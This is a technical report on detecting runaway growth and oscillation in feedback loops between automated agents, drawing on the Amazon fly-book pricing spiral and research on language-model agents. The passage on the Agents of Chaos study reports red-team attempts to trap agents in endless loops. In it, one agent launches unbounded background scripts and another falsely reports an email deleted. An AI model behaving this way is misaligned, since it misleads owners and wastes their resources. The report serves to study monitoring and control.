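# Specifying Runaway Feedback and Oscillation Between Automated Agents

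## What runaway growth and oscillation between automated agents are

An automated agent is a program that acts on its input without a person approving each step. Examples include repricing software in online shops, trading algorithms, network routers, bots that edit Wikipedia and agents built on large language models. Agents form a feedback loop when one agent's output affects its own later input through the other agents' reactions. A disturbance fades in many loops, but in some a quantity grows without limit, swings up and down without settling, or ends up somewhere quite different because of a seemingly trivial difference at the start. To recognise these behaviours in a log, or look for them in a simulation before deployment, engineers need conditions precise enough for a program to check.

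### The book-price case

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon unintentionally drove the price of a biology book above $23 million. The fullest account is a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. A researcher in Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million.

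Eisen kept reloading the page until he found the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping.

The two prices are the state variables of this small system, meaning the measured quantities that describe it at a moment. Their recorded values over one run make up a trace. A round is one full pass around the loop, after which both sellers have responded once. The loop gain is the factor by which one round multiplies a change, and here it is just the product of the two rules:

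0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Each round therefore added about 27% to both prices. Since ln 2 / ln 1.2684 is about 2.9, prices doubled every 2.9 rounds.

The observed prices fit this closely. If the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91 at the first sighting, the more expensive one cost 1.270589 times that, about $2,198,177. Applying the multipliers for two rounds raises the higher price to $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds after the first sighting, the calculated price is $23,698,690, within about $34 of the actual peak. Eisen doesn't date the first sighting, but at one round a day it must have been around 8 April. That is consistent with the "few weeks" he mentions in a post that *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates to 22 April.

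The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long the loop had been running when someone first looked at the prices. A climb from roughly $106 to $1.73 million takes 41 rounds, or about six weeks, assuming that $106 was an ordinary starting price and neither seller changed its rule along the way.

Eisen guesses that profnath chose its rule because it owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had over 125,000 customer ratings in the past year, against over 8,000 for profnath, so some buyers might pay extra for the reassurance. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy the book elsewhere and still make a profit, which a 27% markup would allow. Both motives are sensible, but nobody has confirmed either.

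Each rule also settles on a stable price when the rival's price is fixed. Against a rival who stays at $100, profnath's rule holds at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. A reviewer who tested either seller's software against a fixed market would have found nothing wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that a system can function as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. Rules of both kinds are still ordinary products. Amazon's own repricing tool, described on its *Automate Pricing* page, lets sellers set a price below, above or at a reference price.

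Prices rose because the product of the two sellers' multipliers, the loop gain, was greater than 1. If bordeebook's markup had been smaller than about 0.17%, the loop gain would have been below 1 and prices would have shrunk every round. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the loop gain would have been 0.9966, and prices would have halved in about 204 rounds and kept falling toward zero. With more than two agents, predicting whether prices grow or shrink generally requires the eigenvalues of a matrix instead of a single multiplication.

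The spiral ended because somebody noticed it. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, keeping the same 1.27 multiple. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* reports that the price had risen again to $237.19 by 23 April. Applying the two old multipliers to the 19 April prices does not produce that figure, so somebody had probably changed a rule. A few days later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy and profnath was no longer competing.

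Amazon's tool now has a guard that these two sellers lacked. Sellers set a minimum price and may set a maximum. If they leave the maximum blank, Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* explains, the tool keeps offers from going significantly above recent prices. The tool is also much faster, usually processing a price update in less than 15 minutes, so two sellers reacting to each other could finish a round in half an hour. Ten rounds would take five hours, compared with about ten days for the fly book.

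### Growth, separation and oscillation

People use "divergence" to mean two different things. One is what happened to the price of the fly book, which this report calls unbounded growth, where a state variable would pass every fixed limit if the run went on. The other is trajectory separation, where the distance between two runs that began almost alike grows, although both may stay within narrow limits the whole time. A third, related behaviour is sustained oscillation, where a variable repeatedly rises and falls and the size of the swings does not die away.

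A small trace of each shows how little they have in common.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded growth | 100 | 127 | 161 | 204 | 259 | 328 | 416 | 528 | 670 |
| Separation, run A | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Separation, run B | 0.101 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.808 | 0.616 | 0.232 | 0.464 | 0.928 | 0.856 |
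| Sustained oscillation | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The growth row shows the fly-book loop starting from $100. The separation rows come from a toy rule that doubles the number and drops everything before the decimal point. Every value stays between 0 and 1, but the gap between the runs doubles each round, from 0.001 to 0.256. Someone who watched only run A or only run B would see nothing unusual.

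Populations of language-model agents show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents took turns choosing four of 48 newly generated songs by title, reading the lyrics and recommending the ones they liked. In some "worlds", each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with all worlds starting from zero. Two random halves of a population gave the songs almost the same shares of recommendations when agents could not see the counts. With the counts visible, eight parallel worlds running the same model drifted to clearly different favourites. When the list was also sorted by count, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, in all 13 models. In the vocabulary used here, this is separation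 without unbounded growth, despite the term "runaway cascades" in the title, because a share of recommendations can never exceed 1.

The worlds in that experiment differed in many small ways, since the agents' assigned personas and parts of the title order were random. In a stricter set-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) has a committee of five agents discuss a policy choice with three options for 20 rounds, then replays the discussion with only one token (a word or piece of a word) changed at a selected point. The next agents read the new token in the shared transcript, and it may alter a premise that one of them relies on and contribute to a changed vote. Not every such change reaches the final decision.

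*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known cases of chaotic dynamics (bounded behaviour that is highly sensitive to its starting point) in the frontier systems of early 2025. *Chaos in reason* (2026) has since reported qualitative evidence of such sensitivity in language models that write out their reasoning step by step, but only in single models, not in loops between several.

The oscillation row uses rules from a laboratory market. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) gave participants a dashboard, modelled on commercial repricers, for building rules that match, exceed or undercut a rival's price on a scale from 2 to 10. If a rule would set a price below 2, one option is to jump to the maximum instead. Suppose both sellers choose that option and undercut by 1. They take turns lowering their prices until one reaches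 2, the next seller to move jumps to 10, and the descent begins again. The row shows one seller's price after each round. Hillenbrand and colleagues searched all pairings of 67,068 distinct strategies and found that prices cycle in some stable pairings, where neither seller could earn more by changing its own rule alone, so oscillation doesn't necessarily mean that either seller chose badly.

This feedback can arise among buyers too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market, such as insurance, in which many customers have agents shopping for them. One provider cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The provider responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest, which then raises its price in turn. Each switch is what the customer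 wanted. The example is hypothetical, but it doesn't require agents more capable than those already on sale.

One run can also show more than one of these behaviours, depending on which quantity one looks at. In the fly-book case, the prices grew without bound while the ratio of bordeebook's price to profnath's oscillated, rising to 1.27 whenever bordeebook changed its price and falling to 1.002 whenever profnath did. By Eisen's multipliers, neither price fell during the climb he watched, because profnath raised its own price even when it undercut bordeebook. The Register is therefore wrong to describe the prices as seesawing, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is wrong to say that the two bots repeatedly lowered and raised them.

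### Stating a failure precisely

A specification is a precise condition on traces that determines which runs count as failures, such as "the price stays below 1,000 from round 0 to round 8." "Prices should not get out of hand" is too vague to be a specification, because two people could read the same log and disagree about whether it holds.

Engineers who test control software and robots often write such conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a tutorial account of it. The basic piece is an inequality, such as "price below 1,000", which is true or false at each moment. Two operators then say when it has to be true:

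- "Always within this window" requires the inequality to hold at every moment in the window.
- "Eventually within this window" requires it to hold at one moment in the window at least.

"Always" can be rewritten using "not" and "eventually", and vice versa. A price is always below 1,000 if and only if it is not eventually at or above 1,000, so a designer can start from either the behaviour she wants or the failure she fears and arrive at the same specification.

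A yes-or-no check passes both a price that peaks at 135 and one that peaks at 999, without recording the difference. The violation margin measures how far a trace is from meeting the failure condition, or how far past it. For a limit on a single value, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the margin of "v is at most ε" as ε − v. The margin for "always" is the smallest in the window, because one bad moment breaks the requirement. For "eventually" it is the largest, because one good moment meets the requirement. A positive margin means that the trace satisfies the condition, a negative margin means that it violates the condition, and zero is the boundary.

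Suppose that the two booksellers had kept their old rules after the reset of 19 April. From $134.97 the dearer listing would have gone like this:

| Round | Price | 1,000 − price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134.97 | 865.03 |
| 3 | 275.45 | 724.55 |
| 6 | 562.13 | 437.87 |
| 8 | 904.41 | 95.59 |
| 9 | 1,147.18 | −147.18 |

For the window from round 0 to round 8, the margin of "price always below 1,000" is 95.59, the smallest gap between the price and 1,000 in those rounds. Extending the window by one round changes the margin to −147.18. The margin is a distance in dollars and doesn't measure how fast the price is changing. At round 8 there seems to be $95 to spare, but the price rises by $243 in the next round. Signal temporal logic has a separate measure of robustness against delays, which Tumova and colleagues mention.

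The number makes an automatic search possible. A testing tool such as Ψ-TaLiRo, documented in its *Specifications*, runs a simulation, uses a formula like the one above to turn the trace into a number, and can then compare two runs even when neither has failed yet.

Doing this for runaway loops is difficult for two reasons. The first is that every recorded run is finite, whereas unbounded growth is a claim about what would happen forever. The definition in *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking temporal conditions, allows infinite traces, but log files always end. A recording of the fly-book loop that stops at round 8 passes the test above, while a price that climbs to 1,100 for some ordinary reason and stays there fails it, although it isn't running away. Software conventions can also mislead. *ScanSTL* (2026) cuts off every window where the signal ends, and if this leaves the window of an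 "always" condition empty, it gives the condition a margin of plus infinity. If a run stopped at round 12, a check that the price stays below 1,000 between rounds 20 and 30 would therefore report the largest possible safety margin, even though the run has no data for those rounds.

The other difficulty is that fast change is often right. When the last cheap copy of an out-of-print book sells, the lowest price on the page should jump, and a repricer that didn't follow it would be faulty. When a provider cuts its prices, customers' agents should move quickly. A trace of prices alone may look the same whether the agents are responding to outside news or only to each other. Eisen at first took the million-dollar prices for a joke. He discovered the loop only when he came back to the page, compared the two listings, and found that each price was set at a fixed multiple of the other. Agents with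 less regular rules would leave no such pattern. The page also offered a clue from outside the loop, since it listed fifteen used copies of the same book from $35.54.

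## Choosing the variables to watch

The choice of variables mattered even in the fly-book case, which had only a few. An engineer who logged only the ratio of the two prices would have missed their growth.

Language-model agents offer far more to choose from. What such an agent writes next depends on all the text in its input, often thousands of words, and on the files and web pages it opens. No single number sums that up the way a price sums up a listing, so an engineer has to pick a few that stand in for it. The candidates fall into five families:

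- counters, such as messages, tokens, cost and running processes
- context length, the amount of text the model takes in before it writes
- shared external state, such as files, tickets and prices
- structured outputs, such as votes and preference vectors (lists of the weights an agent gives to each option)
- meaning, measured by text embeddings (lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists)

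### What makes a variable useful

Shares and votes can't grow without limit, so a monitor that tracks only those will miss every runaway of the fly-book kind.

A variable that rises in every healthy run is unsuitable for a growth test. The total number of tokens used, for example, rises whenever agents work, so a growth test on it raises an alarm for any job that lasts long enough.

The variables should capture what drives the next step. If two runs can have the same values and then behave quite differently, the variables leave out something that matters. In the bookseller case, each seller's price determined the other's, so the two prices were enough to predict the next two.

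A variable is less useful to watch if agents can change it without changing the harm. For example, agents that face a limit on messages can pack the same exchange into fewer, longer ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a developer who adjusts prompts until the alarm stops will get the same result.

| | Grows without limit? | Rises in healthy runs? | Drives the next step? | Changes without the harm changing? |
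|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, tokens, cost | Yes | Totals do, rates need not | Hardly | Yes, by merging messages |
| Running processes | Until the machine is full | Usually not | Partly | Yes, by moving work elsewhere |
| Context length | No, each model has a maximum | Yes, until the software shortens it | Partly | Yes, by summarising |
| Shared external state | Often | Depends on the item | Yes, if agents read it | Less easily, if measured at the source |
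| Structured outputs | Votes and shares can't | No | Yes, if other agents or programs act on them | Yes, by voting one way and acting another |
| Embeddings | No | No | Partly | Yes, by rewording |

### Counters and context length

Counters are easy to collect because most software that runs agents already logs them. Rates are more useful than totals, but an hour of useful work and an hour of wasted work can use the same number of tokens. A ratio of tokens to progress, such as tokens per closed ticket, helps, but it is undefined in a period when no ticket closes, which is exactly when the monitor should react. "Tokens since the last closed ticket" avoids this problem because it resets to zero after each success and keeps climbing while the agents are stuck.

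Context length makes costs accelerate even when agents write at a constant pace. In a plain conversation, the model takes in everything written so far before each new message. If every message has m tokens, the total input after n messages is

m × n(n − 1) / 2

If agents reread all earlier messages before writing each new one, a hundred messages of 200 tokens contain 20,000 tokens of text but require 990,000 tokens of input. The total cost therefore accelerates in every long conversation, whether or not anything is wrong.

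An agent's context can't grow forever. OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging, prompts the agent to save important information and then compresses the context. Context length should therefore rise, fall and rise again, and an oscillation test would flag this routine compression.

The best-documented long loop between language-model agents ran on this software. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account, a place on the chat platform Discord and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too, and one of them tried four times to start an endless loop:

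- The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- Ash was to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.
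- The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, starting from a question about agent coordination. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Accounts differ on how the nine-day exchange ended. The case summary gives the token count "so far", as if the agents were still talking, but according to the discussion, the owner stepped in after more than a week.

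Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is about 280 an hour. An alarm on the token rate, set high enough to tolerate ordinary work, would never have gone off. Each message triggered one reply, so the loop gain for messages was 1. The rate stayed roughly flat while the total kept rising for as long as the exchange was allowed to run. The agents designed a coordination protocol together, so the exchange wasn't empty repetition either. It was a failure because somebody other than the owner had set the agents a task with no end, at the owner's expense.

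A count of messages since a person last wrote would probably have caught this. It would also have helped in an earlier incident that gave the team the idea for the experiment. The owner panicked and took Flux down because the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The message count couldn't show those prompts, but a count that restarted with each one would have.

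In the file-monitoring attempt, chat messages stopped after a report of success, but two scripts kept running indefinitely. Only a count of running processes would show that. During the nine-day exchange, Flux likewise set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and such a job can keep running after the conversation ends. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a 2026 paper on finding such loops in program code, applies a similar standard. Its tool reports a loop only if the loop reaches costly or state-growing operations without an effective bound.

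### Shared state and structured outputs

Unlike counters, files, ticket queues and prices are often where the harm occurs, and they help to predict the next step because agents read them before acting. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each kept a file that grew with every exchange and took up space on the owner's disk. A healthy log grows too, so file size alone doesn't show whether something is wrong, but a monitor can compare it with the space available.

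The source of a measurement matters. The same researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Ash's report and the local mailbox would both have indicated success.

A program can compare structured outputs exactly, for example by checking whether two votes match, without interpreting any text. Most structured outputs have fixed limits. A vote among three options has only three possible values, so it can oscillate but can't grow without bound. Preference vectors from a committee allow a finer comparison, because the distance between two runs can widen before any vote changes. If a monitor prompts agents for ratings they wouldn't otherwise give, it should keep the question and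 the answer out of their later input so that the measurement doesn't become part of the feedback loop.

### Measuring meaning

Most of what language-model agents exchange is free text, and embeddings make it possible to compare one text with another. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, applies them to the simplest possible loop, where a model's output becomes its own next input. If aₜ is the text at step t and P is a fixed prompt into which the text goes, the loop is

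aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ))

Each text has an embedding, scaled to length 1. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two embeddings, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice even unrelated texts tend to score high, so Tacheny converts the scores with a curve fitted to people's ratings of sentence pairs and calls the result calibrated similarity. The curve keeps the order of the scores.

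Dispersion measures how spread out a group of texts is. It equals 1 minus the calibrated similarity between the group's centre and the text farthest from it. A cluster is a run of consecutive texts, each with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before, whose dispersion stays below a chosen radius. Two violations in a row don't end a cluster, but a third does. Tacheny then distinguishes three regimes:

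- Contractive: the loop enters one cluster and stays there.
- Oscillatory: the loop alternates among a finite set of recurring clusters.
- Exploratory: the loop keeps moving and finds no stable cluster.

The experiment ran two prompts for 50 steps each on one small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. One prompt was to make the text more fluent while keeping its meaning. Similarity between consecutive texts stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. With a clustering radius of 0.3, the whole run formed one cluster. With 0.2, it formed two, the second lasting from step 21 to the end. Tacheny classes this as contractive. With a radius of 0.1, however, the run passed through five clusters, the last of which ended at step 47, so the classification depends on the radius chosen.

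The other prompt asked the model to summarise the text and negate its main idea. Similarity between consecutive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed at any radius. Tacheny classifies this run as exploratory, and neither run counted as oscillatory.

The negation texts suggest that the loop did oscillate, in the ordinary sense of the word. In the 31 sentences from step 20 to step 50, reality is fluid, subjective or chaotic in every even-numbered sentence and fixed, objective or ordered in every odd-numbered one. The test couldn't detect this because a cluster requires consecutive texts to be similar, and a loop that reverses itself at every step never produces two similar texts in a row. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier might have revealed the pattern.

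Tacheny also describes the exploratory regime as "unbounded divergence", which can't be literally true of these embeddings. Vectors of length 1 all end on the surface of a sphere with radius 1, and

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so no two of them are ever more than 2 apart. The steps in the negation run covered a distance of about 1.0, half the maximum. For a variable of this kind, "unbounded" has to mean failure to settle, for instance that no ten consecutive texts stay within a dispersion of 0.2. A test that waits for the distance to pass every fixed limit will wait forever.

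Wording can behave differently from meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. They compared the texts by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, scaled to text length. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two steps earlier more than the one just before it. On their scale, where 1 means an exact match with the text two steps back, models scored from 0.60 to 0.86. The wording therefore tended to alternate between two forms, and the models that alternated most strongly tended to preserve the meaning best.

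The same thing happens for a while in Tacheny's contractive run. In the ten sentences from step 4 to step 13, music alternately "transcends cultural boundaries" and "bridges cultural divides", though the verb forms vary. The sentence also grows from 11 words to 27 over the 50 steps, with some reversals. The run therefore settles in meaning, oscillates briefly in wording and grows in length.

### Where conversations settle

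Tacheny's loops had one model talking to itself about one sentence. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied loops between two agents. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward from various starting points and then stays in. To look for attractors, they ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one agent arguing for and the other against. They used seven models, plus an eighth in shorter runs. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models.

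One study measured debates between language models in three ways. It computed an embedding of each response and subtracted the average for that topic, so that the subject of the debate wouldn't dominate. A separate language model scored each turn from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement and flattery. After every turn, the debaters also filled in a questionnaire rating their own stance from 1 to 5.

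When a model debated itself, the embeddings began in a shared region and moved toward a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when no sides were assigned, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The models also differed in traits such as how much they commented on the conversation itself, where Claude Haiku scored 0.331 and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.116.

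When different models debated, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter. A partner's usual end point predicts only some of the change, because every model also moved off the line between the two end points, by roughly 0.8 of the distance between them. Part of that movement may be ordinary variation between responses.

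The evidence that each model has its own separate end region is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between two models' end points and divide it by the spread of one model's own. They interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always breaks down as

spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

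The score is therefore above 1 even if the two regions have the same centre, and exactly 2 if they also have the same spread. Four of the eight models score below 2. The regions are also broad. Between the first turn and the last, responses on different topics moved closer together for three models and farther apart for five. A conversation that stops at turn 20 has an end point even if it has not settled.

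The most useful finding for choosing variables is that in Grok 4.1's debates, the embeddings became similar while the stances stayed apart. With Gemini and GPT models, similar embeddings accompanied softer stances or more agreeable language. A monitor that used embeddings to detect agreement would therefore have been accurate for some models but not for Grok.

Longer conversations give better evidence of settling. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), two copies of the same model talked for 60 messages without a task. A judge model assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases. The last two phases make up what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, an exchange of meditative and increasingly symbolic language. Four of seven models reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there,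 while the other three mostly didn't. However, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of those four.

Settling isn't necessarily harmful. After these conversations, the models that had room to improve responded safely to dangerous requests more often. The gain was larger after conversations that had reached the attractor, but those conversations came largely from different models than the others did, so the attractor may not be the cause. The judge's phases can show where a conversation has settled, but determining whether that counts as a failure requires a separate measure.

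### One pair of agents, four verdicts

Suppose a testing agent opens tickets for a website and a repair agent closes them. Each closed ticket leads to two follow-ups, one to check the repair and one to document it, and the agents treat these as ordinary tickets. The agents also keep switching the site's page timeout between 30 seconds, which cuts off some slow pages, and 60 seconds, which annoys visitors. Each agent sends one message per round, however many tickets the message covers.

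| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Steady |
| Tickets opened | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Growing |
| Waiting time (seconds) | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 | Oscillating |
| Similarity of the repair agent's message to its last one | – | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Settling |

All four readings are correct, but someone who saw only messages and similarity on a dashboard would think the two agents were finishing a job. That mistake is serious if staff have to read the tickets, because round 20 alone would add 524,288. The timing of the measurements also matters, because someone who checked the waiting time only in odd-numbered rounds would find 30 seconds every time.

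### Choosing a small set

Monitoring every variable would produce too many false alarms. If each variable triggers a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs, independently of the others, a monitor that reacts to any one of 20 variables will give a false alarm in about 18% of healthy runs. With three variables, the rate drops to about 3%.

Requiring two signals to agree can cut false alarms sharply. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, recorded 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant made up of several agents. They labelled 57 as "bad cycles", in which agents repeated work without progress or hit a limit on repeated calls. Then they compared ways of finding them:

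| Method | Bad runs found | Flagged runs that were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often one component calls another | 44% | 5% |
| Look for repeated sequences of calls | 88% | 30% |
| Look for near-identical outputs, by embedding | 91% | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 86% | 62% |

Picking runs at random would find a bad one 3.6% of the time, and the plain call count did little better. Embeddings failed mostly on price data, because different companies' price histories looked almost the same. The combined method missed slightly more bad runs than either of its parts but produced far fewer false alarms. George and colleagues report each method at the thresholds that scored best on these same runs, so accuracy on new runs would probably be lower.

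A reasonable procedure for choosing the set has five steps:

1. Name the harm and measure it where it occurs. For the website agents, that means counting tickets in the ticket system, not in the agents' summaries.
2. List what each agent reads before it acts, and choose at least one variable from that list. The waiting time qualifies, because both agents respond to it.
3. Add one measure of cost against progress, such as tokens since a person last accepted a repair. If the agents could mark repairs as accepted themselves, they could improve the number without fixing anything.
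4. Check that the set can show each behaviour of concern. Unbounded growth needs a variable without a ceiling. Oscillation needs one that can fall as well as rise, which rules out running totals. Trajectory separation needs one that allows a comparison between two runs at the same round.
5. Try the set on recorded healthy runs and on runs with a deliberate fault, such as a follow-up rule that doubles the tickets. Drop any variable whose removal changes no verdict, and look for a new one if a faulty run still passes.

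## Writing unbounded growth as a condition that a finite run can meet

Every log ends, so nobody can prove from a log that a ticket count that doubles every round will keep growing, or that a flat one will stay flat. A usable specification has to replace "grows without limit" with a condition that a finite run can meet. Any such condition will miss some runaways or flag some harmless runs.

### What a finite run can settle

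Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, explain where the difficulty comes from. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Two kinds of property matter here:

- A safety property rules out a bad event. Any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the damage.
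- A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. However a run has begun, some continuation would still satisfy it.

"The price never exceeds $1,000" is a safety property, and a single price of $1,001 permanently violates it. "The agents eventually close the ticket" is a liveness property. A ticket that is still open after a million rounds doesn't violate it, because the agents might close the ticket in the next round.

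"The price eventually passes every limit" is also a liveness property, because any price history so far could continue with an endless climb. Its negation, "the price stays below some limit", is a liveness property too, because any history could continue at a constant price. A finite log can therefore neither prove nor refute unbounded growth. Staying below a particular limit, such as $1,000, is a safety property that a finite log can violate, but infinitely many higher limits will remain that the price has not passed.

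Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agents close the ticket without using more than 50,000 tokens" combines a safety property (staying within the token limit) with a liveness property (closing the ticket). Adding a deadline makes the whole requirement a safety property. If the agents must close the ticket within 20 rounds, a log of 20 rounds is enough to detect a failure. Growth can be handled the same way, once someone chooses the numbers.

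### Four conditions and what they miss

Let x(t) be the value of a state variable in round t, and assume that it is positive. Its log growth in that round is

g(t) = ln(x(t) / x(t − 1))

Logarithms are convenient because the growth of successive rounds adds up. A 10% rise is a log growth of 0.095, and the fly-book loop gain of 1.2684 is a log growth of 0.238. Four conditions can stand in for unbounded growth:

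- Fixed ceiling: x(t) > C in some round t.
- Average log growth over a window of w rounds: ln(x(t) / x(t − w)) / w > r.
- Growth above a set rate q for k rounds in a row: x(s) / x(s − 1) > 1 + q for every round s from t − k + 1 to t.
- Rising growth rate: g(s) > g(s − 1) for every round s from t − k + 1 to t.

The table shows the first round in which each condition holds for each of five made-up traces. The ceiling is 1,000. The average covers five rounds and must exceed 0.10. The last two conditions must hold for three rounds in a row, with q at 10%.

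| Trace | Ceiling | Average growth | Three rounds above 10% | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price from $100, loop gain 1.2684 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Never |
| Price from $100, loop gain 1.05 | 48 | Never | Never | Never |
| Price from $100, rising by 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and so on | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Price of $50, then 60, 72, 86, 90, and 90 ever after | Never | 5 | 3 | Never |
| Total messages, two per round from round 1 | 501 | 6 | 4 | Never |

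In the first row, the first alarm goes off at $204.07, when the price has risen by more than 10% three times in a row. The second goes off seven rounds later, when the price passes the ceiling at $1,077.86, more than five times as high.

Every runaway eventually passes a fixed ceiling, so the only question is how much harm it does first. With the fly-book loop gain, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the alarm by only about ten rounds, but by then the price is also ten times as high. A ceiling also flags anything legitimately expensive.

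The average uses only the first and last values in the window, so a single jump of 65% in five otherwise flat rounds meets the condition. The condition therefore can't distinguish a runaway from a single correction.

Requiring several rounds of growth in a row solves that problem but creates others. One round without enough growth resets the count. The sampling interval matters too, because a log that records bordeebook's price twice a day would alternate between a 27% rise and no change, and the condition would never hold. The condition also misses slow runaways, such as the price in the second row, which doubles about every 14 rounds. Lowering the required growth rate catches more of them, but a rate of zero would also include bounded growth. For example, a price that goes 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on rises in every round but never reaches 200.

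A rising growth rate gives the earliest warning when a loop speeds up, for instance because each round draws in more agents. The fly-book loop doesn't meet this condition because its growth rate is constant apart from rounding to cents. The condition is also the most sensitive to noise. If the errors in the logged values of ln x are independent and have equal variance, the error in the change in growth rate has six times that variance.

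The recovering price in the fourth row triggers a false alarm under two of the four conditions. A seller who ends a clearance sale might produce this trace.

### Growth at a constant rate

The message total in the last row needs separate treatment. Two agents that exchange two messages per round have sent 2t messages by round t, so the total grows in that round by

1 / (t − 1)

That is 100% in round 2, 10% in round 11 and 1% in round 101. The log growth falls towards zero even though the total would eventually pass any limit if the exchange went on. Two of the growth conditions therefore raise an alarm at the start of every conversation, healthy or not, and neither holds again after round 12. If an engineer ignores the opening rounds to avoid these false alarms, none of the growth conditions can catch the loop. A growth test on messages per round wouldn't catch it either, as the nine-day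 exchange between Ash and Flux showed.

Only a budget, a ceiling on the running total, catches a loop of this kind. At a steady pace, a budget of 20,000 tokens would have ended that exchange on about the third day. It would also end any useful conversation of the same length, unless a person could renew the budget.

### A test for noisy values

Recorded prices and message rates also move for reasons unrelated to the loop, and random ups and downs will sometimes produce three large rises in a row. Economists face this problem when they look for speculative bubbles. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, developed a widely used test that compares the recorded values with a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random change. The test estimates this regression:

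Δy(t) = α + β × y(t − 1) + ψ₁ × Δy(t − 1) + … + ψₖ × Δy(t − k) + ε(t)

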